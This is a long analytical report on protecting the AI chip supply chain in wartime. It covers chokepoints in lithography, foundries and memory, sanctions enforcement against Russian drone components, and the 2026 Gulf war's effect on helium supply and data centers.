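# Monitoring and protecting the AI chip supply chain in wartime

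## How AI chips are made and moved, and why war would put them at risk

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. The best known are the data center processors made by the American company Nvidia. Compute is the total processing power of a stock of these chips, and it limits how large a model a company can train and how many users it can serve. Making a single AI chip requires firms in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Several steps are chokepoints, meaning that only one or a few firms or countries can perform them and nobody can replace those suppliers quickly.

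Much of this work happens in places that a war could reach. Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's advanced processors. South Korea, which borders a hostile North Korea, makes most of the memory used with them. Military planners were slow to address this risk. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study completed in August 2022 (Martin, Baldwin et al., 2023), noted that planning scenarios for a conflict over Taiwan did not count the loss of Taiwan's chip output as a likely consequence.

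### From the design to the data center

This section uses Nvidia's Rubin processor, the core of its Vera Rubin platform, as an example. Nvidia designs the processor but owns no factory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates shipments from company accounts and press reports, tracks five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Their chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, and all but Huawei are American companies. A war in East Asia would leave most of their engineers and design files unharmed. But the companies could not easily switch manufacturers, because engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work.

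Lithography machines use light to project a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 names Canon and Nikon of Japan as its main competitors in the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV). ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all kinds in 2025. It buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German firm, Carl Zeiss SMT, and warns investors that if Zeiss stopped producing for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Zeiss and most of the other key suppliers run only a few plants each. heise online's *Lithography systems*, a German news report from April 2026, cites Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf as reasons ASML can raise its output only gradually.

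Nobody has yet had to replace ASML, but China is trying to because export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods to listed countries or buyers, or require a licence for it) prevent it from buying EUV machines. Its progress is the closest evidence we have of how long replacement takes. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's own history to forecast commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s, and machines for immersion DUV, the most capable form of the older method, in the mid-2030s. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers. Low and colleagues acknowledge that state money and the chance to follow a path ASML has already found could bring the dates forward.

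Reports from 2026 are consistent with China needing many years to match ASML. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, described a 15-watt prototype of the light source, one part of an EUV machine, that was still three to five years from mass production. ASML had demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025. An allied effort to rebuild ASML after an attack should go faster than China's because it would start with surviving engineers, drawings and suppliers, but nobody knows how much faster.

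Lithography happens inside a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Nvidia hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and SMIC of China had 5.4 percent (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

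Those shares cover contract chips of every kind, but TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, puts it at roughly 90 percent. That figure comes from a 2024 magazine article, so it leaves out most of what TSMC's first fab in Arizona has produced since. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) also gives 90 percent, but for chips made in Taiwan rather than chips made by TSMC. Both figures are rounded, and the true one may now be slightly lower. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, largely because it needs a cleanroom, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Fabs also need materials from far away. Chinese companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, and their germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and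 2024. Much of the helium comes from Qatar.

The Rubin processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack is made of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, with connections wide enough to feed the processor at full speed. Memory had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated booms and busts have left three main ones. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) estimates their shares of high-bandwidth memory revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron of the United States (the sum is 101 because of rounding). Samsung may have taken the lead since. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that puts third-quarter revenue at $8.7 billion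 for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. For a wartime planner, the ranking matters less than where the memory is made, because both leaders are South Korean and make it largely at home. A new memory fab, like a processor fab, takes years to build.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and nearly every major AI chip relies on its method, called CoWoS. Packaging is the only step for which recent history shows how fast capacity can grow. In 2023, packaging capacity was a binding limit on AI chip output. TSMC then expanded it greatly, and by 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis described it as "tight but easing", although a lack of CoWoS capacity reportedly still led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. The shortage therefore took about three years to ease, in peacetime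 and with the market leader adding capacity.

Other companies mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from September 2026, counts 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan for Vera Rubin alone. AMD's rival system, Helios, depends on the packaging firms Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision Industries and on the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, all of them Taiwanese. None of these companies is a chokepoint like Zeiss. Server assembly needs neither an EUV machine nor a fab's cleanroom. It should be the quickest of the steps on the island to set up elsewhere, but moving so many suppliers at once would be hard.

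AI chips are suited to air freight because they are small, light and worth thousands or tens of thousands of dollars each, and an island has no road or railway to use instead. South Korea also exports high-bandwidth memory, with 22 percent going to Malaysia in September 2026, according to 권. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, has historically shipped them by air and only recently began to send some by sea, where the risk of delay and damage is higher. A lost fab can be rebuilt, but a closed air route cannot be replaced by construction. A blockade, the use of force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching a territory, would close ports and airports at the same time, and shipments would have to wait until it ended.

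Most AI chips end up in data centers owned by large American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chips already installed will keep working whatever happens in Taiwan, so a halt in production would stop compute from growing but would not reduce the existing stock.

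### Four tasks in wartime

A government at war would have four jobs along this route: keep its own supply running, deny supply to the enemy, know where chips are, and guard the sites and routes.

Keeping supply running means repairs, spare parts, substitute sources and, once those fall short, rationing. Martin and colleagues tested this in a tabletop exercise with American officials and people from chip-using industries, in which China quarantined Taiwan. In the version where Taiwan accepted unification, industry participants feared rash action by the US government more than Chinese ownership of TSMC. When Taiwan resisted and the chips stopped coming, they wanted the government to allocate what was left. Participants also proposed stockpiling and recycling, but Martin and colleagues thought neither was likely to work. Switching production from one product to another is more realistic, as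 long as the fabs are still standing. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, the company shifted its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, for which it had firm orders from American customers.

Denying supply starts in peacetime with export controls. ASML already needs licenses to export EUV systems and certain immersion DUV systems. CNAS proposes a list of approved buyers for high-bandwidth memory, arguing that only a handful of companies have any use for it in raw form. In a war, denial also means making a fab or a machine useless to an enemy who captures it. Chokepoints make both kinds of denial possible, since a ban on something that ten countries sell achieves little. However, denial costs the seller revenue. Customers in China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, even under the controls then in force.

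The third job, knowing where chips are, is difficult because chips are small and buyers can resell them. Smugglers can also hide a chip's destination by sending it through a third country, a practice called transshipment. Location verification means checking, by technical or physical means, that a chip is where its owner says it is. CNAS argues that without such checks, no one can confirm that exported chips stay out of the wrong hands. A wartime government would also want to know where its allies' chips are, at least to learn how much compute the alliance could use.

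Guarding sites and routes is the job most familiar to soldiers, and there are few enough sites to list. ASML does all its manufacturing in and around Veldhoven and Eindhoven in the Netherlands, in Berlin, in Wilton and San Diego in the United States, in Pyeongtaek in South Korea, and in Linkou and Tainan in Taiwan. The company warns that events such as sabotage and cyberattacks could interrupt work there, and that it might have no alternative capacity after a major disruption. Guarding TSMC's plants would do little to protect the supply chain if a missile or a computer virus stopped the optics plant in Germany.

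These jobs conflict. The fab an ally most wants to keep open is also the one it least wants captured, and preparing to disable that fab puts the ally's own chip supply at risk. CNAS wants the United States to sell AI chips freely to allies, partly because most chip exports go to data centers that American companies build abroad, but each of those data centers is another site to count and defend. Moving fabs out of Taiwan would spread the risk, but it might also weaken the "silicon shield," the protection from attack that Taiwan's importance in chipmaking is thought to provide.

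### The argument for priority

Armies have many supply lines to protect, among them fuel, food and ammunition. The argument for putting AI chips high on the list goes like this:

1. Armed forces, and the economies that pay for them, depend on compute.
2. Chips were already the tightest limit on the growth of AI in 2026, so no slack exists from which to make good a loss.
3. Lost capacity takes years to rebuild.
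4. So a government that waits for the damage before it acts will go without for most of the war, and should protect the supply beforehand.

The premise with the least evidence is that economies and militaries depend on compute. The economic claim is well supported for chips in general. Martin and colleagues found semiconductors in effectively every sector of the American economy, and their exercise, which excluded war as an option by design, left players choosing between capitulation and a depression. But these findings cover the chips in cars and telephones as well as those in data centers. On the military side, CNAS warns that China could use additional compute against American interests, but doesn't work out what a given amount would do for an army. Forces that rely on AI for intelligence, planning and cyber operations would plausibly be weakened by a shortage of compute, though how badly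 and how soon is a matter of judgment.

The evidence for scarcity is much stronger. CNAS found that electricity for data centers was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, but that by May 2026 the main limit was the supply of chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, but could not buy chips as fast as they wanted. The shortage arose because chipmakers had overbuilt after the pandemic, and TSMC and the major memory firms then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand took off. Utilization of TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make Rubin, rose from around 70 percent in early 2025 to 100 percent, and at times higher, by the end of the year, with the company postponing maintenance to reach that level. Customers had booked the next generation through 2028 and had reserved all the output of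 a fourth Arizona fab before construction began.

Memory was just as scarce. Making a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as making a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so producing more of it for AI leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025.

CNAS bases its case for a chip shortage partly on a table of quotations from executives, but people who buy or sell chips have an interest in talking about a shortage. The executives also didn't all agree, and Microsoft was still naming energy as its main worry in late 2025. Prices are stronger evidence. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although old computing hardware normally gets cheaper.

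The shortage also continued after the spring. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines and those one generation older were full in the second quarter (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). By October, SK hynix had long-term agreements with 14 major customers and an operating margin of 80 percent (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). On December 1, 박 (2026) reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that TrendForce expected contract prices for DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory, to rise another 15 to 20 percent in the last quarter of the year. TSMC's chief executive has said that supply can meet demand in 2027, but SK hynix's chief executive has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

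A peacetime shortage means that no idle fab is ready to take over in a war, but existing capacity could be reallocated. Phone makers have historically used far more advanced wafer capacity than AI companies, which got their share by outbidding them. A wartime government could order phone makers' capacity transferred to AI chips. A depression would also cut commercial demand for AI. However, this reserve exists only while the fabs and the routes out of them survive, and most advanced fabs are in Taiwan.

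The premise about rebuilding rests on the lead times of the individual steps and one estimate of the total. In 2022, Martin and colleagues estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough fabs to offset the loss of Taiwan's production, and they called their assumptions about tools, permits and labor optimistic. TSMC has since opened one of six planned Arizona fabs, which helps, but enormous growth in demand for advanced chips has made the loss harder to offset. The delays also probably would not run in parallel, because every country that lost its supply would order machines from ASML in the same months, and ASML would be waiting for Zeiss. Martin and colleagues thought China might build new fabs faster, but they had not analyzed how soon Chinese firms could reproduce Western tools.

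The main reason to doubt that AI chips would matter much in a war is that most weapons do not contain them. A guided missile or a drone needs microcontrollers, radio chips, power regulators and sensors. Manufacturers make parts like these with older lithography in many fabs across many countries, often for a few dollars apiece. A weapon tends to keep the same parts for much of its service life, so an army can stockpile them. An AI chip comes from essentially one foundry, costs thousands of times as much, and affects the fighting only indirectly, through a data center. A navy that lost its supply of AI chips could keep firing its missiles. New AI chips also take months to fabricate, and packaging, assembly and installation add more time, so both sides would fight a war of a few weeks with the compute they had on the first day.

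The two kinds of chip overlap somewhat in use, as Martin and colleagues note that leading-edge chips also go into the most advanced military electronics. A shortage of cheap chips can also hold up expensive goods. In 2021 carmakers left unfinished vehicles on factory lots because they lacked parts worth a few dollars, at an estimated cost to the industry of $210 billion. In a short war, the older chips probably deserve the first protected cargo flights. The case for giving AI chips priority depends on the war lasting, or on the years after it, when a side that has lost its fabs would still be waiting for new ones.

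## Tracking chips bound for Russian weapons since 2022

The largest attempt so far to track chips during a war involves the cheap ones inside missiles and drones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and eight other members of a sanctions coalition restricted sales of the electronics that Russian arms makers need. Enforcement has since become routine. Investigators identify parts in the wreckage of Russian weapons, officials add the matching customs codes to a shared list, and economists search trade records for the countries that pass the goods on. Governments then sanction the traders and ask manufacturers to check their customers.

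### From wreckage to customs codes

In 2026 a specialist from a Ukrainian engineering regiment took apart the flight computer of a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone that had come down in the Poltava region. InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026) reports that the computer's nine circuit boards were almost undamaged, and that the specialist identified 105 components by comparing the markings on the chips with manufacturers' registers. At least 80 came from American companies, 61 of them from Texas Instruments and a firm it had bought. Someone had scraped the markings off many of the processors to make tracing harder.

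Some markings also give a date. In a Geran-4 shot down near Kyiv on August 12, 2026, one American diode carried the code 2607, meaning the seventh week of 2026. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that 12 of the drone's parts had readable dates: seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. None could have come from a stockpile built before the war. The markings don't identify the seller, though. When Yurchenko and partner outlets sent photographs to three manufacturers, two described their compliance policies without explaining the parts, and one never replied.

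Ukrainian military intelligence publishes such finds in an open database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,107 components from 208 weapons on September 30, 2026. In mid-August, TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* reported 5,816 components from 202 weapons. The growth partly reflects how much wreckage investigators have examined, so it doesn't measure Russian imports.

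Officials turn these finds into the Common High Priority List, which the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan maintain together. Its entries are six-digit customs codes, the same ones that customs services around the world use to record trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency of the US Commerce Department, published 38 codes in July 2023 and BIS later added seven. The version in BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50, in these tiers:

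| Tier | Codes | What it contains | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits: processors and controllers, memory, amplifiers, others | Guided weapons need them, Russia does not make them and few others do |
| 2 | 5 | Network equipment, radio navigation devices, capacitors, other electrical parts | Russia may make some but prefers those from the coalition |
| 3.A | 16 | Diodes, transistors, connectors, antennas, cameras, power converters | Russian weapons use them, but more countries sell them |
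| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, sights and other optics, aircraft parts, navigation instruments | Mechanical and other parts of Russian weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Machines for making chips, printed circuits, test instruments | Russia can use them to produce and test electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Russia can use them to make precise metal parts |

A single customs code can cover very different chips. The code for processors and controllers includes microcontrollers worth a few dollars as well as much larger chips, and the 50 codes include some items from the American control category for advanced AI chips. But because every country's figures use the same codes, economists can see when exports of one kind of chip to Russia collapse in the Netherlands and rise in Hong Kong.

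For goods under the nine codes in Tiers 1 and 2 of the list, BIS recommends questions for companies to ask customers before a sale and supplies a sample certification form, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*, a summary by the American law firm Kelley Drye. BIS can put foreign firms that divert goods on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Since December 2023 the United States has also threatened secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry.

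### What the trade records show

Direct sales from the coalition to Russia have almost disappeared, and China has taken over most of the trade. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a series from the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), puts China's share of listed imports at 75 to 85 percent, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war. The shift had begun by 2022, when Russia's chip imports from China rose to well over $500 million from $200 million the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Those imports included products from Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments. bne IntelliNews reported a KSE finding that almost half of the battlefield goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023 were manufactured on behalf of coalition companies.

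Hong Kong matters most for Tier 1. Before the invasion, Russia bought these chips mainly from the Netherlands and apparently stocked up, as Dutch deliveries jumped from about $20 million a month to $63 million in December 2021. Hong Kong then became the largest source. According to an earlier edition of the tracker, by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), its reported deliveries hardly make up for the lost Dutch ones, and some are probably Western chips resold at a markup. Hong Kong's government enforces only United Nations sanctions. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) found that 38 percent of the Hong Kong suppliers it examined opened after the invasion.

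Trade through smaller routes rises and falls quickly. Between 2021 and 2023, Russia's imports of sanctioned goods from Turkey grew by 224 percent and those from Armenia by 1,012 percent, both from a low base. India's sales of Tier 3.A goods to Russia averaged at most about $10 million a month in 2023, then reached $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association that July to warn about payments for such goods, and in September sales fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues take this as evidence of the power of secondary sanctions. The timing is consistent with their view, but India may have had other reasons to cut sales, and sanctions would be harder to impose on large Chinese banks.

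Trade records list some goods under the wrong product code or country. A Hong Kong intermediary shipped an Italian drilling head to Russia as "working tools", according to German court records described by the ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists. *Lost in transit* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) documented a simpler method, in which exporters send goods across Russia to a neighboring country but the goods never arrive.

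Researchers disagree most about how far the volume of trade fell. The KSE tracker shows that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods was down by more than half for an extended period and is still below its pre-war level. However, *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024), from the Brussels institute Bruegel, found that imports of battlefield goods had nearly returned to their pre-invasion level. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) calculated in *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief from the French institute CEPII, that by 2023 sellers outside the coalition had fully replaced the coalition's supply of 73 percent of the priority products.

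Part of this gap comes from incomplete trade records. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so the KSE tracker adds up what other countries report selling to it. Emlinger and Lefebvre instead had Russian import declarations up to June 2024. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the listed goods in 2023, publishes no figures by product, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Risinger and colleagues compared exporters' reports with Russian records of individual transactions and found that the reports miss a meaningful share of the trade. China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the difference. The tracker therefore probably overstates the fall.

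However, imports did fall, at least across sanctioned goods as a whole. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) also used Russian customs data, comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned products before and after the invasion. It found that total imports of sanctioned products, including rerouted goods, were down 27 percent through 2023. This figure covers sanctioned products of every kind, and Emlinger and Lefebvre found that outside sellers had fully replaced only 37 percent of that wider group. The two studies are consistent if Russia put most of its effort into replacing the goods its arms industry needed.

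The price estimates also look inconsistent until one asks what each compares. Three of them matter most:

- Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, compared prices over time. The median price of sanctioned goods that Russia bought from China rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, according to Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) gives a rise of 9 percent for similar Chinese goods sent elsewhere. (Ma attaches the 9 percent to Russia's other suppliers instead, which fits poorly with the Turkish markups of 25 to 55 percent in the same study.)
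- Emlinger and Lefebvre compared Russia with other buyers of the same product from the same country. Priority goods from outside the coalition became 122 percent more expensive for Russia.
- Risinger and Hilgenstock measured the level of prices in 2025, not the change. Russia paid a premium of about 300 percent, or four times what China's other customers paid. It already paid a premium in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better goods or smaller lots, so the controls don't explain all of it.

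The premium is much smaller when measured against world prices. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that for most of the war Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price, because its suppliers outside China charged little extra for the highest-value tiers. Chinese goods also tend to have lower base prices. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that before the war Russia's imports from coalition countries cost 78 percent more on average than those from elsewhere. Much of the premium Russia now pays may only raise the price of a Chinese part to that of the Western part it replaced.

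The extra money goes to sellers and carriers. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that transport and insurance costs for priority goods from outside the coalition rose 53 percent. Their figures imply that sellers also raised their prices by about 45 percent, for a combined increase of 122 percent. They found no clear sign that the cost of buying Western goods and reselling them had pushed prices up, and concluded that sellers had mainly increased their profit margins.

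Higher prices also make dollar figures overstate the volume of trade. Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia grew 76 percent in value between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell 13 percent. Emlinger and Lefebvre cite tapered roller bearings as a product whose imports recovered, but they chart these imports in dollars. Korhonen and Simola found that the Chinese price of those bearings had nearly quadrupled.

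### Whether the controls worked

The August drone is the strongest evidence for the view that the controls failed. Its newest dated parts, timing chips with the markings of an American company, left a production line in March 2026. Within about five months they had passed through the middlemen, gone into a drone at a factory in Tatarstan and flown to the Kyiv region, which leaves little time for the controls to have delayed them. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the drone contained 98 foreign parts, 76 of them American. A newer model, the Geran-5, had 81 American parts among 115.

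The markups look too small to stop production. If the 98 parts normally cost $5 each, or $490 in total, quadrupling their price would add only about $1,500 to the cost of a drone that sells for tens of thousands. Middlemen are also easy to replace. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, describes chains of three or four of them, and Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, wrote that new ones appear almost as quickly as governments sanction the old ones. By then Russia was building more than 100 ballistic and other high-speed missiles a month. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a Bank of Finland paper, also describes how each new round of controls leads to new ways around them.

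Wreckage, however, comes only from weapons that Russia managed to build, so it can't show how many more Russia would have built with free access to parts. Studies of firms come closer to answering that. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian companies which had relied on soon-to-be-sanctioned imports lost 14 percent of their output through 2023, and that competitors did not make up the loss. Firms along the military supply chain suffered similar declines. These losses show that the ban did more than create paperwork, though the data end in 2023 and measure firms' output rather than the number of missiles built. Quality probably suffered too. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites surveys in which Russian firms often rated the substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, as worse.

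Both camps can cite the evidence on substitution. Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics in the older Geran-2 by May 2026, which suggests that Western parts had become harder to get. But over 70 percent of the foreign parts in the newer jet-powered models still come from American companies. Russian designers may lack good replacements for those parts, or they may find the American parts so easy to buy that replacing them isn't worth the work.

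Weak enforcement explains some of the leakage, at least since 2025. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) cites a law firm's count of six corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, totaling $5.6 million. In the same period, BIS fined a single company, Applied Materials, $252 million for exports to China. The Justice Department disbanded its Russia sanctions unit in February 2025, and the Entity List gained no new names for more than a year. The head of BIS told Congress that the bureau's penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but that figure covers all countries, so it is weak evidence about enforcement on Russia. Vlasiuk wants all the allies to sanction the same missile makers, restrict about 110 materials used in missiles and tighten export licensing for electronics.

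The controls made Russia's imports smaller, more expensive and probably worse, but did not keep chips out of the weapons Russia most wanted to build, in large part because those weapons need so few chips relative to global trade. TechRadar put Russia's target for August 2026 at 11,000 strike drones. If each carried as many foreign parts as the August Geran-4, Russia would need roughly 1.1 million parts a month, a tiny amount for the chip industry. Even before the war, Russia took an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of listed goods. Diverted parts are therefore hard to spot in ordinary trade with Hong Kong or Turkey, and perfect enforcement would have been very hard even with more effort.

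### How AI chips compare

AI chips should be easier to follow than microcontrollers. Very few companies make them, while Russian drones contain parts that come from dozens of manufacturers and are resold by distributors around the world. A million dollars buys 200,000 small chips at $5 each, enough for about 2,000 drones like the one shot down in August, but only 33 AI chips at $30,000 each, enough for about four servers. An enemy that wanted useful amounts of compute would have to move many shipments of heavy, expensive cargo, then find a building with the electricity and cooling to run the servers.

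The high price of AI chips also makes careful smuggling profitable. Nvidia processors worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on authorizing chips over mobile networks. In the cases it describes, investigators pieced together the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, much as they do with microcontrollers. The maker usually knows the first buyer of an AI server but can lose track of it after a resale, and even old chips are valuable enough to resell. A delay of months would matter less than in the drone war, because a data center uses its chips for years and an investigator who arrives late can still find them there.

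A Russian drone needs its chips on board, so someone has to carry them across a border, where a customs officer has at least a chance of seeing them. AI chips can be used remotely, so a military planner can rent them in another country through a cloud service, and no customs record will show it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls on AI chips rest on the assumption that governments can check the end user, detect diversion and block access through the cloud, but don't themselves provide the means to do so.

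Ukrainian engineers also could not recover data center AI chips from wreckage and read their date codes, because the chips would sit in buildings behind enemy lines. Livingstone names Nvidia among the companies whose components Russian missile makers still obtain, but these are presumably small modules that Nvidia sells for other uses, since a data center processor needs far more power and cooling than a missile can supply. To track data center processors, allied governments would have to rely on sales records, intelligence and any data the chips themselves could transmit.

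## The 2026 Iran war: helium cut off and data centers struck

After the sanctions on Russia tested whether a coalition could keep chips from an enemy, the 2026 war in the Persian Gulf tested whether the United States and its partners could keep their own supply running under attack. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against Gulf states that host American bases. Within three days, Qatar had stopped producing helium, a gas that fabs can't do without, and three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain had lost power. Fabs found other helium and kept working, but the data centers were still out of service in the autumn.

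### Why helium cannot wait

Helium conducts heat very well, and fabs use it mainly for cooling. Etching machines remove material from a wafer to form transistors, and the temperature has to stay constant across the whole wafer. The machines therefore blow helium over the back of the wafer to draw heat away, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University explained to Chan (2026) in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*. Current processes have no workable substitute. Kara (2026), in the British security analysis *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, notes that helium also cools parts of EUV lithography machines and carries reactive gases into the chambers where thin films form on the wafer. According to Kara, chipmaking uses about 24 percent of the helium consumed worldwide.

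Gas companies get helium as a byproduct of natural gas, so a gas plant that shuts down also stops making helium. Qatar produces about 30 percent of the world's supply at one site, Ras Laffan, which is also the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas. The plant cools the helium to a liquid at about −269°C and loads it into insulated containers, which slow the warming but can't stop it. Chan reports that a container holds its helium for 35 to 48 days, while Kara gives 40 to 60. After that, helium gas escapes through pressure valves that open to keep the container from bursting, so a fab can't rely on a cargo that has been stuck in port for two months.

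The containers were also scarce. Each costs about $1 million, so the industry keeps few spares, and about 200 were stuck in the Middle East in March. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Chan that the shortage would probably be worst in the first months, while suppliers moved containers to places where they could be filled.

Qatar's state gas company stopped production on March 2 because of Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying customers. Iran struck Ras Laffan again on March 18 and 19, and the company then reported damage that would take years to repair. Meanwhile the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, was closed to Western commercial shipping, and according to Kara it was still closed in June. Either the shutdown or the closure alone would have stopped Qatar's exports.

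Kara estimates that 30 to 38 percent of the world's helium supply disappeared. The lasting damage is much smaller. The company expected the March strikes to cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent, which is 4 or 5 percent of world supply. Most of the missing helium could therefore return once the plant restarts and ships can pass, although Kara reports that restoring full capacity will take three to five years.

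A ship loaded at Ras Laffan has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz to leave the Gulf, and the Cape of Good Hope is in the opposite direction from East Asia. This makes it hard to follow Kara's account of carriers avoiding the strait by sending containers around the Cape, a detour of 10 to 14 days during which much of the helium boils off. The detour could only have affected helium from elsewhere or containers that had left the Gulf by road.

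### How exposed Asian chipmakers were

South Korea bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar, according to a Fitch Ratings report cited by Chan. Because of the war, the South Korean government put helium on a list of 14 chipmaking materials to monitor.

Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025. Another figure in circulation, 69 percent, is for 2024 and covers all the Gulf states. If both figures count the same goods, Qatar's share rose by at least 19 percentage points in a year. That is possible, since Hsiao also reports that the share had been 46 percent four years earlier. But "rare gases" is a broader category than helium, which may account for some of the gap. Either way, Taiwan had become more dependent on a single plant that ships through the Strait of Hormuz,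 while its chips were becoming more valuable.

Import shares also don't account for the helium that chipmakers already have in stock. Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices in Seoul, thought Samsung and SK hynix probably had enough for several months, though both companies declined to discuss it. Kara gives 60 to 90 days for East Asian fabs in general. Containers already at sea when the war began provided a few more weeks of supply, and nobody had run out by March 21.

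### Rationing and a new main supplier

Helium spot prices doubled in the first three weeks of the war. The increase had little direct effect on fabs, because spot trades normally make up only about 2 percent of the market and chipmakers buy under long-term contracts. Kornbluth expected contract prices to rise as well if the outage lasted. Feldgoise thought fabs would pay the higher prices, since helium is a small part of the cost of a chip.

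Suppliers also ration helium by how important they judge each use to be, and chipmaking and medicine come first. Kara reports that gas companies heavily cut shipments to hard drive makers, which fill their largest models with helium, and that prices for those drives rose by 20 to 50 percent. Cloud companies buy such drives in bulk, so giving fabs priority raised costs for data centers.

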